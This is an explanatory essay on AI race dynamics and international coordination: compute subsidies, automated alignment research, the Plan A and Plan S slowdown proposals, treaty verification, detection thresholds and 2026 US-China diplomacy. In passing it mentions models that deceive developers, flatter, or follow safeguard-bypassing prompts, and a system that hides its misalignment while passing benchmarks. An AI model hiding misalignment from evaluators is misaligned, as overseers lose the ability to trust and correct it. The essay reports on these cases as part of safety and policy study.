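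If a developer doubles the computing power it devotes to each use, its odds of avoiding a disaster change by a factor of 2^(α − θβ). If α and β are both 0.5 and the odds start at 4 to 1 (an 80 percent chance of avoiding disaster), doubling raises that chance to about 83 percent when θ is 0.5 but lowers it to about 74 percent when θ is 2. Jensen and colleagues find that, for identical competitors, cheaper computing power reduces safety whenever θ is greater than α/β, and that a higher price would then make the race safer.

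They also consider subsidising one developer's computing power. A very large subsidy can make the risk as low as a government likes, because rivals can hardly compete and the favoured developer can focus on safety. This might not work if the developer also wanted powerful AI sooner for its own sake. A moderate subsidy can make the race more dangerous, even if it goes to the more cautious developer, because the rival may cut back on safety to keep up.

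These findings come from solving the model numerically for many combinations of values, so they aren't general proofs. They also concern subsidies for computing power that a developer can use however it likes. Paying directly for safety research would avoid part of the problem, though developers could still move their own money into performance in response. Jensen and colleagues suggest studying discounts for developers that commit to a certain level of safety. Such a discount would be a small agreement, and somebody would have to check that the developer kept it.

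### Research that helps rivals agree

Some technical work affects the race by changing what competitors know about the danger or about one another. In the two-firm illustration, if the true hazard is 0.06 but both firms believe it is 0.015, they race and face a 45 percent chance of disaster over ten years. Convincing evidence of the true hazard would make racing irrational for them, although it would not make any system safer. An experiment that shows a model deceiving its developers could have this effect, provided the least worried competitor accepts the result.

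A leading country can also trade research results for a rival's restraint. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, model a pact in which a lagging country agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other technical discoveries in return. They find that such a pact can sometimes be self-enforcing. But if the leader shared a partial safety advance for the technology both were racing to deploy, a cautious rival might be tempted to deploy that technology.

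Other researchers work on technical ways to check what a rival is training without seeing its secrets, and the main benefit of this work is political.

More safety research can therefore also make coordination easier. A government can't enforce a risk ceiling until researchers can measure the risk, and companies have less reason to resist or evade a rule if complying with it is cheap. Someone whose high estimate is driven by race dynamics could reasonably spend most of a research budget on cheap safeguards, evidence and verification, and would have less reason to spend it on small improvements to systems that developers are holding back as too dangerous.

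### Could AI do the safety research?

Safety research may soon become much cheaper because AI systems can do some of it. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested this on ten known faults, such as deception, flattery, and compliance with prompts designed to bypass a model's safeguards. AI agents proposed training methods and data to reduce each fault while largely preserving the model's general ability.

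The agents' best methods significantly reduced the faults and outperformed ideas from experienced human researchers. The methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in longer conversations designed to expose bad behaviour, and on models up to 4.7 times as large as the original. Starting the agents with human ideas did not improve the results. Chen and colleagues conclude that automating this kind of work may be practical in the near term.

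Because these methods largely preserved general ability, they should lower the safety tax as well as the danger. But the agents could measure their progress on public benchmarks, and a system that hid its misalignment, as Kokotajlo fears, might do well on all of them. The jump to a model 4.7 times as large is also modest compared with the gap between today's models and superintelligence.

AI can speed up capability research in much the same way, by proposing training methods and testing them on benchmarks. Gan's main calculation assumes that only capability research gets this benefit, becoming ten times as fast by the end of the takeoff period. If safety research sped up as much and the laboratories kept the same pace, his formulas would put the risk at about 41 percent instead of 75 percent. If the laboratories responded by racing as fast as they could, the risk would be about 51 percent.

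Even an equal improvement leaves so much risk because racing laboratories have the strongest AI researchers for only the last three months. Slowing development at that stage would give those researchers more time, so automation makes a well-timed common rule more useful.

Automation may help capability research more than safety research. Developers can usually tell whether a model has become more capable, but they may not be able to tell whether it has become more honest, so automated researchers will probably improve capability faster. Developers also decide how many of these researchers work on safety, and in a race they still have reasons to assign most of them to capability. A rule that reserved a minimum share of computing power for safety research would apply to automated researchers too, since they need computing power to run.

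## What would an agreement between rivals contain, and could they check it?

No authority stands above rival states, so each government in an agreement has to check that the other is complying and discover any cheating early enough to respond. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) points out that rivals have accepted such checks before: in 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union admitted each other's inspectors to their missile sites. But a missile has only one use, while people can use the same AI chips to answer customers' questions one day and train a more dangerous model the next. An AI agreement therefore has to cover how people use the chips as well as how many they have.

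### Plan A, Plan S and a draft treaty

The most detailed proposal is Plan A, the verified slowdown in *AI 2040*. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, companies would have built superintelligence in 2030, and the agreement delays this until 2040. The plan has five stages:

1. In 2029 the United States and China declare their computing power and stop training new models. Existing models continue to serve customers.
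2. The two governments move almost all AI chips into licensed data centres, where each side's auditors can inspect the other's work.
3. In the early 2030s companies start training again, under a limit on capability that both countries raise at the same time.
4. In the mid-2030s the countries pause at systems about as capable as the best human experts. They keep these systems in heavily guarded data centres and set them to work on alignment.
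5. Development continues only when the countries are confident in the results, which in the scenario happens around 2040.

The pause at the fourth stage can continue indefinitely if nobody solves alignment, according to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of Kokotajlo's interview with 80,000 Hours.

Once training resumes, companies must publish their algorithms and give outsiders access to their models, though they keep the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) private. *total research transparency would be nice* describes this openness as the main way the two countries would decide what to regulate. Each country would see what the other's researchers are doing, and if it objected to some of the research, the two would discuss whether to ban that work.

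*AI 2040* also outlines Plan S, a coordinated halt that would last at least several years, and perhaps decades, before anyone built more capable systems. It is less detailed than Plan A, but one author wrote in the discussion under the AI Futures Project's announcement that it might be better.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the full text of a treaty for such a halt, though governments do not yet have the political will to adopt it. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares also work. The treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 basic arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10^22. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations, so the ban would cover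 training runs as large as some that companies had already completed by 2025.

Nobody could keep more than 16 H100s, or equivalent chips, outside a monitored facility. The H100 is an Nvidia AI chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at half their top speed, 16 of these chips would take about a week to reach the monitoring threshold and two years to reach the banned level.

The treaty would also ban research that leads towards superintelligence, because limits on chips become less effective as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of capability falls to a third every year. At that rate, in a little over four years, a training run at the monitoring threshold would produce a model as capable as one trained at the ban threshold today. The halt would end only when conditions were met such as a record of several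 years of solving alignment problems, and wide agreement that the methods used would work for superintelligence.

What happens after a pause matters as much as its length. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) extends his model of a race to two countries and puts the risk of catastrophe at 80 percent if both race. A joint two-year pause, with safety research continuing, lowers the risk to 7 percent if the first country to finish can then end the danger from the other. If the other country instead keeps developing on its own until it finishes too, the risk is 79 percent. These figures are illustrative and depend on the 75 percent assumption from his earlier work, but they suggest that a pause followed by unsupervised development could reduce the risk very little.

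### When is a lasting halt better?

The choice between Plan A and Plan S depends on how long an agreement can last and whether more capable AI helps safety research. If agreements tend to break down and stronger systems speed up alignment work, *AI 2040* favours Plan A. A halt that collapsed after five years would yield five years of human research, while Plan A might also have added the work of a great many AI researchers by then. Plan S is preferable if the agreement would hold and stronger systems would bring more danger than help.

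Some past agreements have lasted far longer than others. Scott Alexander, who wrote part of the scenario, notes in *Introducing Plan A* that the START treaties on US and Russian nuclear weapons held for decades before lapsing in 2026, while the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. One *AI 2040* author estimates a 35 to 40 percent chance that a slowdown deal would dissolve or lose much of its force within five years. If that risk stayed constant, the deal would have about a one in three chance of surviving intact from 2029 to 2040, and about a one in ten chance of lasting 25 years. Those odds are a strong argument against a halt lasting decades, but they also mean that Plan A would probably fail before it was finished.

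Supporters of a long halt doubt that AI can do the research Plan A needs. Scher and colleagues argue that the first systems able to attempt it may be too weak to solve alignment for superintelligence, and that more capable ones would be harder to trust. They want the halt to begin before anyone builds AI that can automate AI research. After that, inspectors would have to control how people run existing models as well as how they train new ones, which would be far more intrusive.

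It is less clear how people would use several decades. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one reader proposed raising human intelligence so that more capable people could decide what to build. A scenario author replied that such a change was very unlikely to reach most people even within 60 years. Another participant preferred to restrict the supply of chips heavily while letting research on algorithms continue, and thought this alone might gain 15 to 30 years.

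If the agreement is fragile and stronger AI also doesn't help with safety, neither plan gains much. The most useful work would then be making the agreement last.

### What inspectors would have to check

Suppose a government declares ten data centres and says they only serve customers. Its rival has to check that the declared work is real, that the ten data centres do nothing else, and that there isn't an eleventh, and no single method can establish all three.

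| Method | What it can show | Does it exist yet? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking new chips | Where chips go when they leave the factory | Partly, through export controls | Auditors at factories and restrictions on buyers |
| Searching for existing chips | Whether a country has large undeclared data centres | Partly, through satellite images and sales records | Intelligence work and compulsory reporting |
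| Inspecting data centres | Whether the declared chips are there and the monitoring equipment is intact | Only in other fields, such as arms control | Exposure of commercial and military secrets |
| Monitoring chip use | Whether chips run existing models or train new ones | Perhaps one to two years away | Developing the equipment and fitting it everywhere |
| Interviews, whistleblowers and spying | Whether researchers are working on banned projects | Yes, but governments have yet to organise it for this purpose | Surveillance of thousands of researchers |

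New chips are the easiest to track because few companies can design or make them. *Introducing Plan A* names Nvidia and Huawei among the designers, and TSMC, Intel and SMIC among the manufacturers. The United States and China have enough influence over these companies to make them sell only to licensed customers. Existing export controls do part of this job. The US think tank IFP recommends that officials track where American chips go, and that intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor computing power in other countries without their cooperation.

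Monitoring chip use is the least developed method. From outside, a data centre looks much the same whether it is serving customers or training a model. Its operator could record every job, so that an inspector can repeat a random sample and compare the results. If 1 percent of the records were false, an inspector who repeated 300 jobs would have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one false record. A dishonest operator could leave jobs out of the records, so the inspector also has to compare the total recorded work with the amount the chips could have done. Chips can also give slightly different results when they repeat the same job, which makes it harder to tell a false record from an honest one.

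A cruder solution is equipment that lets chips run finished models but not train new ones. This could support the early stages of Plan A, when all training stops. Rodriguez and Cox say engineers still have to build kits for converting existing data centres. *Introducing Plan A* estimates that suitable monitoring technology will take one to two years. Until it is ready, Scher and colleagues propose giving inspectors continuous physical access to the chips. They warn that controls built into chips can't replace a search for hidden chips, because the owner of a hidden chip could refuse to install the update those controls need.

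Inspectors with enough physical access to rule out cheating may also learn things that help their own country. According to earlier research that Gan cites, arms control is rare because of this conflict between openness and security. His own calculations count only the resources that monitoring uses, so they leave out this risk.

Monitoring researchers can reveal work that counting chips could miss. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI. If several hundred of them stopped publishing and moved to the same remote town, an intelligence agency would have good reason to investigate. But a treaty that bans research needs constant monitoring, which a government could misuse against its critics. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this danger but reply that a race leading to superintelligence in the hands of a few people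 carries a greater risk of tyranny.

### Could the rivals find nearly every chip?

*AI 2040* estimates that the two countries could trace 98.5 percent of existing chips, according to *Introducing Plan A*. Most chips are in giant data centres that use as much electricity as a power plant produces, and sales records would lead inspectors to most of the others. By November 2025, the research group Epoch AI had used satellite images and public records to map data centres with only an estimated 15 percent of the AI computing power that manufacturers had delivered. Governments would also have inspectors, company records and spies, but they have never tried such a search against a country determined to hide chips. *Additional research for plan a* admits to "substantial uncertainty" about covert projects and reports that team members had different intuitions about them.

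The number of hidden chips matters more than their share of the total. *AI 2040* assumes a covert project with the equivalent of about 500,000 H100s at a time when the world has about 200 million. That is a quarter of 1 percent, but it is more than 30,000 times what the draft treaty would let anyone keep without monitoring. If those chips all worked together at half speed, they would exceed the treaty's training limit in about half an hour.

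How dangerous the hidden chips would be depends mainly on algorithms. According to the scenario, a country using the hidden 1.5 percent of its chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. But if algorithms kept improving at the rate Scher and colleagues cite, and the covert project learned of every improvement, then in just under four years those chips could train whatever the country's entire stock could have trained at the start. However, one commentator on the plan thinks most chips fail after about five years of use, so a covert project without new supplies would shrink. Finding 98.5 percent of the chips might therefore be enough for an agreement that lasted a few years, but one that lasted decades would also require the countries to control the spread of better algorithms.

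### How likely must detection be?

Monitoring can deter cheating without catching every cheat. A country has reason to comply if

chance of detection × loss if detected ≥ chance of escaping detection × gain from cheating.

Here detection means discovery early enough for the rival to respond. Gan illustrates the condition with invented values. To each country, keeping the agreement is worth 2.5, cheating successfully is worth 3.2, and an open race is worth 1.0. Cheating therefore gains 0.7 if it succeeds, and loses 1.5 if the rival finds out in time and starts racing too. If p is the chance of detection, compliance pays when

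1.5p ≥ 0.7(1 − p),

or when p is at least 32 percent.

That is a modest requirement, but it only removes the incentive to cheat. A country that cheated anyway would still succeed 68 percent of the time, so a government that feared a reckless rival would want much better odds. To cut the chance of success to 10 percent, inspectors would have to find violations about six times as fast. In Gan's example, the burden of such inspections would outweigh each country's gain from the agreement.

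### Why delay in detection matters

Fudenberg and Koh calculate how much delay competitors can tolerate. In this version of their model, a firm sees its rival's progress only when the rival deploys an AI model, after a fixed lag. A firm that breaks an understanding to pace development can race in secret for the whole lag. By the time its rival notices, the firm has a lead that lasts even if the rival races at full speed.

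In the earlier illustration, where pacing needs a yearly hazard of at least 0.02, the formulas give the following limits with a discount rate of 0.10:

| Hazard per year | Longest lag at which pacing can last |
|---|---|
| 0.021 | 5 months |
| 0.025 | 2.2 years |
| 0.03 | 4.8 years |
| 0.04 | 12.5 years |
| 0.05 or more | Any lag |

The lags are long because profits grow slowly in this invented example. If every rate were ten times as high, the lags would be a tenth as long. Delay does the most harm when firms only slightly prefer pacing to racing, because even a small head start can then tempt them to race. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators inside companies could reduce the lag by reporting on models before deployment.

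### Why an agreement may have a time limit

In an agreement between countries, the time available to respond to cheating may shrink while the agreement is in force. In Gan's example, the follower is six months behind, but it would need 12 months to catch up if the leader halted, because most of its progress comes from copying the leader and there is less to copy as the gap closes. At the start of a joint pause, the leader therefore has 12 months to discover a secret programme and restart its own.

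Both countries continue to acquire chips during the pause. A secret programme that starts later therefore has more computing power and catches up in less time, even though the visible gap between the two countries hasn't changed. Inspectors then have less time to find it, which makes inspection more expensive.

| Months into the pause | Time a secret programme needs to catch up | Value of the agreement after paying for monitoring | Better than a race, worth 1.0? |
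|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 1.64 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.30 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.04 | Barely |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 0.70 | No |

The agreement stops being worthwhile after 18.9 months, whereas the pause at expert level in Plan A is supposed to last five years. The limit moves a long way when the assumptions change:

- Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to 31.8 months, and doubling it makes any agreement impossible.
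- If the leader needs two months to restart after an alarm, the limit falls to 10.9 months.
- If both countries commit to the same safety research and can verify it, the limit rises to 25.5 months, because keeping the agreement becomes safer and so more valuable.
- If the follower has as much computing power as the leader but is still six months behind, it can catch up in 4.4 months. No agreement is then possible unless monitoring becomes cheaper.

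In the formulas, the time to respond shrinks only because computing power grows. An agreement that also froze each country's stock of chips would keep that time at 12 months, which is an argument against building data centres during a pause.

The dates are not predictions, because Gan chose the values of cooperating, cheating and racing, and has no evidence for them. He also treats any loss of the lead as decisive, but in his own calibration, if a leader paused for three years and a follower overtook it, the follower would still finish second, because the leader would do faster research once it restarted. If only finishing first mattered, this follower would gain nothing by cheating.

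A very high risk from racing also makes cheating harder to deter. The leader deters cheating by threatening to race again, but nobody will believe the threat if racing is worse than falling behind. When Gan puts the risk from an immediate race at 80 percent, no amount of monitoring can deter cheating for the first six months. Safety research during the pause makes the threat credible by making racing less dangerous, but at the original monitoring cost the agreement works only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Governments that shared a high estimate of the risk from racing would gain a great deal from an agreement, but they would need some other way to punish cheating.

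### Threatening to destroy data centres

One such punishment is losing the chips. In the compliance example, if a detected cheat got 0 instead of 1.0, the required chance of detection would fall from 32 to 22 percent. Fudenberg and Koh note that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang have also described how threats to sabotage or destroy a rival's data centres might sustain cooperation.

*AI 2040* calls its version "mutually assured compute destruction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutually assured destruction. China builds its new data centres in Canada and the United States builds its own in Mongolia, so each country's chips are where its rival can easily reach them. If the deal collapses, American and Canadian forces will move to seize the Chinese data centres, and China will destroy its chips so that the United States can't take them. The same applies in reverse in Mongolia. Neither country could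 then use the chips it had built up during the agreement to win a race.

This avoids an attack on either country's home territory, but it is still a military operation against the property of a nuclear-armed state. The owner might defend the site or retaliate elsewhere. A false alarm could also set off the destruction. If the chance of a serious false alarm were 1 percent each month, the chance of at least one in five years would be 45 percent. Gan's model leaves out this risk because it assumes every finding is true. If destruction is the only punishment, a government may overlook small violations, which its rival could exploit. The draft treaty would start with diplomacy and sanctions, and move on to disrupting a project only if they failed.

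The destruction might also fail, leaving the chips in place. Plan A has the countries build huge numbers of data centres during the agreement, so if it collapsed, a new race would start with far more computing power than the old one. The researcher Tom Davidson has compared this computing power to dry tinder. Gan's formulas imply that a full-speed takeoff that takes 18 months at the start of a pause would take 6.5 months if the race resumed two years later, and about one month if it resumed after five years. The last figure assumes a thousandfold increase in chips, which is probably more than factories could supply. Researchers would know more about safety when the race resumed, but they would have hardly any time to notice a mistake.

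Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the scenario, accepts that building the data centres makes sense only if rapid progress has large benefits and both the monitoring and the destruction are reliable. The opposite approach is to dismantle existing chips and the factories that make them. Scher and colleagues estimate that a country might then need a decade or more to rebuild, giving others plenty of time to intervene. They decided against dismantling because it would also end the safe uses of today's AI.

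### Algorithms that need fewer chips

Every check on chips works only if dangerous AI needs many of them. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one reader argued that researchers who share their work freely will probably find a method that runs on modest hardware, and wanted to criminalize spreading such advances. A scenario author replied that restricting what researchers can say would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Plan A instead tries to slow research on algorithms and to get most of its progress from additional chips, which inspectors can count.

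If someone found such a method, keeping it secret would not preserve the agreement either. Another participant pointed out that if only the American and Chinese governments had it, each could run superintelligent systems without the other knowing. The agreement would then depend on both governments being too frightened of the technology to use it.

The draft treaty bans research to prevent the discovery, so it would have to stop rare leaps as well as steady progress. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed for a given capability by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. Inspectors might have little warning of another such leap. If it happened in a secret laboratory, they would have to learn of it from an informer or a spy.

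### When the alarm works and nobody acts

A monitoring system can report a violation, but people have to decide what to do about it. Gan cites a US assessment of the START treaties that distinguished collecting information from judging whether a violation mattered and from having a response ready in time.

In the failures *AI 2040* imagines, the monitoring mostly works. Instead, regulators defer to the companies they oversee, and officials who want a project to succeed underestimate its risks. In another, a national leader pushes ahead openly and dares the rest of the world to stop him. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan gives governments no procedure for deciding what to allow, though it explains at length how they would see each other's computing power.

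An agreement could settle some decisions in advance. For example, it might require all training to stop within a week if inspectors found more than 10,000 chips unaccounted for, unless both governments agreed to let it continue. Training would then have to stop even if the governments couldn't agree on how to respond. But the rule would also halt training after every serious counting error, and either government could use a disputed count to hold up the other's work.

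## What if the institutions that must coordinate are the ones expected to fail?

A common rule removes most of the danger in Gan's model, but only if a government adopts and enforces it. People with race-driven estimates often doubt that any government will. Ben, who in the earlier example put the risk at 60 percent in a race and 10 percent at a safe pace, is one of them. His distrust of institutions raises his overall estimate and makes him doubt that anyone will adopt the response he most wants.

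But low odds don't make a common rule less worth working for. If p is the chance that institutions impose a safe pace, Ben's overall estimate is 60 − 50p percent. Raising p by one percentage point lowers the estimate by half a point, whether p starts at 5 percent or 50. His pessimism should change his plans only if it also means his efforts would do little to raise p.

The answer depends on why the institutions are expected to fail. They may be too slow. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares them to Treebeard, the Tolkien character who needs a day to say hello to another tree. People can help a slow government by preparing laws and equipment before it needs them. If officials don't understand the danger, better evidence could help. It is harder to see what would help if they understand it and still prefer to race.

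### What odds make a rule worth pursuing?

Judging a response takes three numbers: how much it would reduce the risk if it worked, how likely it is to work, and how far extra effort would change that likelihood. The first comes from Gan's illustrative figures, which start from an assumed 75 percent risk. The last column of the table shows how likely each response must be to work for its average reduction in risk to match that of a guaranteed 25 percent improvement in the productivity of safety research.

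| Response | Risk if it works | Points removed | Chance of success needed to match the research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common rule without a time limit | 6% | 69 | 13% |
| Common rule that may cause at most 12 months' delay | 47% | 28 | 32% |
| One laboratory nearly stops | 57% | 18 | 50% |
| Safety research becomes 25% more productive | 66% | 9 | 100% |

For example, a 13 percent chance of removing 69 points gives an expected reduction of about 9 points. The common rule would need a 26 percent chance to match one laboratory's restraint, or a 64 percent chance if the rule had the time limit.

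These thresholds assume that a failed attempt leaves the risk at 75 percent and that the research succeeds. If the research had only an even chance of success, the first two thresholds would fall by half. They would rise if the research achieved more. In Gan's model, doubling the research's productivity lowers the risk by 31 percentage points, so the common rule would need a 45 percent chance of success to match it.

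### What does extra effort achieve?

Next year's budget can buy only a small increase in the chance of a common rule or a small part of the 25 percent improvement in research. Suppose a charity could either fund a campaign that raises the chance of an unlimited common rule from 10 to 10.2 percent, or pay for one hundredth of the research improvement. The campaign would remove about 0.14 percentage points of risk and the research 0.09, so the campaign is the better choice, even though a 10 percent chance is below the 13 percent threshold. If the campaign could raise the chance by only 0.1 points, the research would be better, even if the rule had started with a 60 percent chance.

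Effort often achieves less when the odds of success are low. If a campaign multiplies the odds of success by 1.1, it raises a 50 percent chance by 2.4 percentage points but a 5 percent chance by only 0.5. But a cause that most people consider hopeless attracts few campaigners, so the most useful work may not have been done yet.

Political change also tends to come in bursts. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that an accident will make governments willing to act for six months. If monitoring equipment and a draft law are ready, they pass a rule half the time. If not, they pass one only one time in ten. Preparation then raises the chance of a rule by 12 percentage points, which lowers the risk by about 8 points, almost as much as the research does. Engineers may need one to two years to develop the equipment, so they would have to start before the accident.

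### How likely is an agreement?

*AI 2040* puts the chance of Plan A, or something like it, at 5 to 20 percent, according to Rodriguez and Cox (2026). At those odds, a response that removed 69 points would be worth 3 to 14 points on average, so the range includes the 13 percent threshold. The comparison is rough, because Gan's rule binds three laboratories in one country while Plan A has to bind several countries.

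Semafor compared the plan to a fairy tale in which world leaders suddenly set aside politics and self-interest. The people behind the plan know that few governments may be willing to listen. Kokotajlo said it was "still good to recommend what would actually be good", according to Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence*. Both views are reasonable if the plan has about a 10 percent chance of success, since it would probably fail but could still be worth a great deal of work.

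Kokotajlo doesn't think the two countries would have to trust each other. He compares Plan A to the alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union in the Second World War, when officials coordinated constantly even though the Soviet Union was spying on the American atomic bomb project. But Germany had already attacked the Soviet Union and declared war on the United States. AI has not yet harmed either country on that scale, so their leaders have less reason to put their rivalry aside.

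He also thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. This order could reduce the risk even if China never joined, which a single estimate for Plan A doesn't show. Suppose Congress has a 30 percent chance of passing a rule, and China then has a 30 percent chance of joining. A joint rule that cuts the risk to 6 percent has only a 9 percent chance. But there is also a 21 percent chance of a national rule alone, which might still cut the risk to 47 percent. Together, these two outcomes lower the expected risk by about 12 points, compared with 6 if Congress refused to act until China agreed.

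Greenblatt gives more weight to worlds where neither government does much. People can prepare for his Plans C and D without waiting for a treaty, because both depend on a company's own staff and leaders. Both plans aim to hand the safety work to AI systems, and he accepts that the result may be "janky" under Plan C.

Gan's figures support putting technical work into such worlds, because the 25 percent improvement in research removes 9 points of risk if laboratories race but only about 1 point under a common rule. A technical researcher should therefore mostly plan for politics to fail. Others may still have reason to work on politics. Greenblatt recommends building political will when companies make almost no safety effort, since nobody inside them would then use the technical work.

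### What companies and the US government said in 2026

In July 2026, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government for tools to slow AI development if that became necessary (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). A government could develop such tools without first deciding to slow anything, so this request is easier to grant than a request for a slowdown.

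In September, Amodei called for slower AI development. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest laboratories endorsed the idea within nine hours. Policymakers around the world had mixed reactions, according to *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* (White).

On 30 November Amodei published a second essay, proposing federal laws. He wants companies to assess the risks before each training run, before using a model internally, and before releasing it, according to UA.News. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies. According to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*, the government could temporarily halt development of a model too powerful to contain easily, and developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using their latest models to train new ones.

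Unlike anything in the White House Accord, the waiting period would be a common rule that directly limits how fast every US developer could use AI to improve AI. It resembles the AI Futures Project's proposal that only older models should help with research, though that example used nine months instead of two or three months.

OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed their own limits on superintelligence that day, arguing that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it was far beyond human understanding. This reason for limits would remain even if researchers solved alignment, but the two men had not specified a limit that an auditor could check.

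These companies' public support removes one obstacle to a law, but it is weak evidence that they would accept a strict one. A company can endorse pacing in general and still oppose a rule that would slow its next model. Congress may matter more. The Business Times reports that large Democratic gains in the November midterm elections, together with public concern about AI, made safety legislation more likely.

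President Trump had long insisted that regulating AI would hold back American innovation and help China take the lead. On 20 November, after meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, he announced that the two countries would adopt "joint guardrails" and said AI might be "too super". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he gave no details of what the guardrails would contain, how they would apply or when negotiations would take place.

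Trump's Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said on the same day that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. So the administration had become willing to discuss safety with China but had not agreed to slow down.

### What the United States and China have agreed

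In late September, the U.S. and China set up a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are nearly identical except that the American one calls the technology "Super Intelligence" and the Chinese one calls it AI. Both describe the dialogue as an exchange of views on risks and benefits, and neither mentions a limit on development.

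Before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said the dialogue would also help the countries avoid misunderstandings and share good methods for testing advanced models, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. At the meeting on 19 November, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. The state news agency Xinhua reported that Xi also wanted the countries to work together to keep AI under human control (quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). The agreement concerns military use of AI, so a country could keep it while developing more powerful systems as fast as possible.

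The incident channel may do more to prepare the US and China for a common rule. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology policy specialist Paul Triolo says each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which were serious enough to share. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests one example might be an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Exchanging such reports would give both governments some of the staff and procedures that a verified slowdown needs.

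Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the September summit's limited results may be close to the most the relationship allows. China is behind in AI but close enough to believe it can catch up, which gives it a reason to keep competing. The United States also tightened its chip restrictions three days before the Shenzhen meeting. The new measures cover foreign data centres where Chinese organisations can rent advanced chips.

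Trump also said he would penalise companies that build data centres outside the United States. Plan A would put new American data centres in Mongolia, so his announcement makes that part of the plan less likely, even if both countries negotiate seriously about safety.

### How coordination could make things worse

Governments could abuse the power that an agreement would give them over companies and researchers. Plan A tries to reduce this danger by leaving each country to regulate its own companies and by requiring companies to publish the values they train into their systems.

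How much this danger matters depends on a person's catastrophe estimate. Suppose a rule would raise the chance of a permanent dictatorship by 8 percentage points. Someone who thinks it would also cut the risk of a catastrophe caused by racing from 75 to 6 percent should still support it, but someone who thinks it would cut that risk from 10 to 3 percent should oppose it if they consider the two outcomes equally bad.

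Plan A would also spread power by letting other companies and countries catch up with the leaders. If the agreement then collapsed, the race would have more competitors, and they would be closer together. Both changes usually make a race more dangerous in the formal models.

The competitors would also have perhaps 10 or 100 times as much computing power as before the deal, by Kokotajlo's estimate. Suppose this raised the risk from racing to 90 percent, from 75 percent without an agreement. If an agreement that held would leave a 6 percent risk, it would be worthwhile only if it had at least an 18 percent chance of holding. If it would leave a 47 percent risk, it would need a 35 percent chance. One *AI 2040* author's estimate, discussed earlier, gives a deal roughly a one in three chance of surviving until 2040, which is enough in the first case but slightly too low in the second. Safety research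 during the agreement might make the later race less dangerous, which would lower both thresholds.

Finally, people would have to wait longer for the benefits of advanced AI. Semafor argues that existing systems could support years of innovation even if frontier development stopped, as long as companies built enough data centres. Kokotajlo likewise thinks AI frozen at its mid-2026 level would change the world as much as the internet did, over about 20 years. People may therefore lose less from a delay than its length suggests, but they would still wait longer for anything that only more capable systems could provide, such as some medical treatments.

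In Gan's model, laboratories that race finish after 18 months with a 25 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe, while laboratories under a common rule finish after 69 months with a 94 percent chance. Waiting has the greater expected benefit unless each month of delay reduces the value of the benefits by at least 2.6 percent. If the risk of catastrophe from racing is 25 percent instead of 75, the threshold falls to about 0.8 percent under his formulas.

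Some people might reasonably be that impatient. Suppose a disease kills half of its remaining patients every two years, and only the AI at the end of the takeoff period could cure it. With the 75 percent risk, a patient has about a 15 percent chance of living to receive the cure if laboratories race, and 13 percent under the common rule. But a catastrophe would also kill healthy people, so the patient's interest in speed conflicts with theirs.

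### When is a mixed strategy better?

*A playbook for AI risk reduction focused on misaligned AI* recommends working on several responses at once: alignment research, standards and monitoring, careful AI projects that succeed commercially, and information security. Whether a mixture is better than a single response depends largely on how the value of each changes as people put more into it.

The next table uses invented returns to show why. Suppose people can put all their effort into research, all into campaigning for a common rule, or half into each. Full research effort lowers the risk in a race from 75 to 66 percent, and half the effort lowers it to 69 percent. If the rule takes effect, the risk is 5 or 6 percent, but the rule has only a 5 percent chance of taking effect if nobody campaigns for it. In the middle column, half the campaign raises that chance to 12 percent and the full campaign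 raises it to 15 percent. In the last column, half the campaign leaves the chance at 5 percent and the full campaign raises it to 20 percent.

| Use of effort | Overall risk if the first half of the campaign achieves most | Overall risk if only the full campaign works |
|---|---|---|
| All on research | 63% | 63% |
| Half on each | 61% | 66% |
| All on campaigning | 65% | 61% |

A mixture is best in the middle column because the first half of each effort does more than the second. It is the worst choice in the last column because the campaign gets too little support to succeed and the research gets only half of what it could use. A campaign to win a close vote in Congress might fit the last column, whereas years of drafting laws and testing monitoring equipment probably give more gradual returns.

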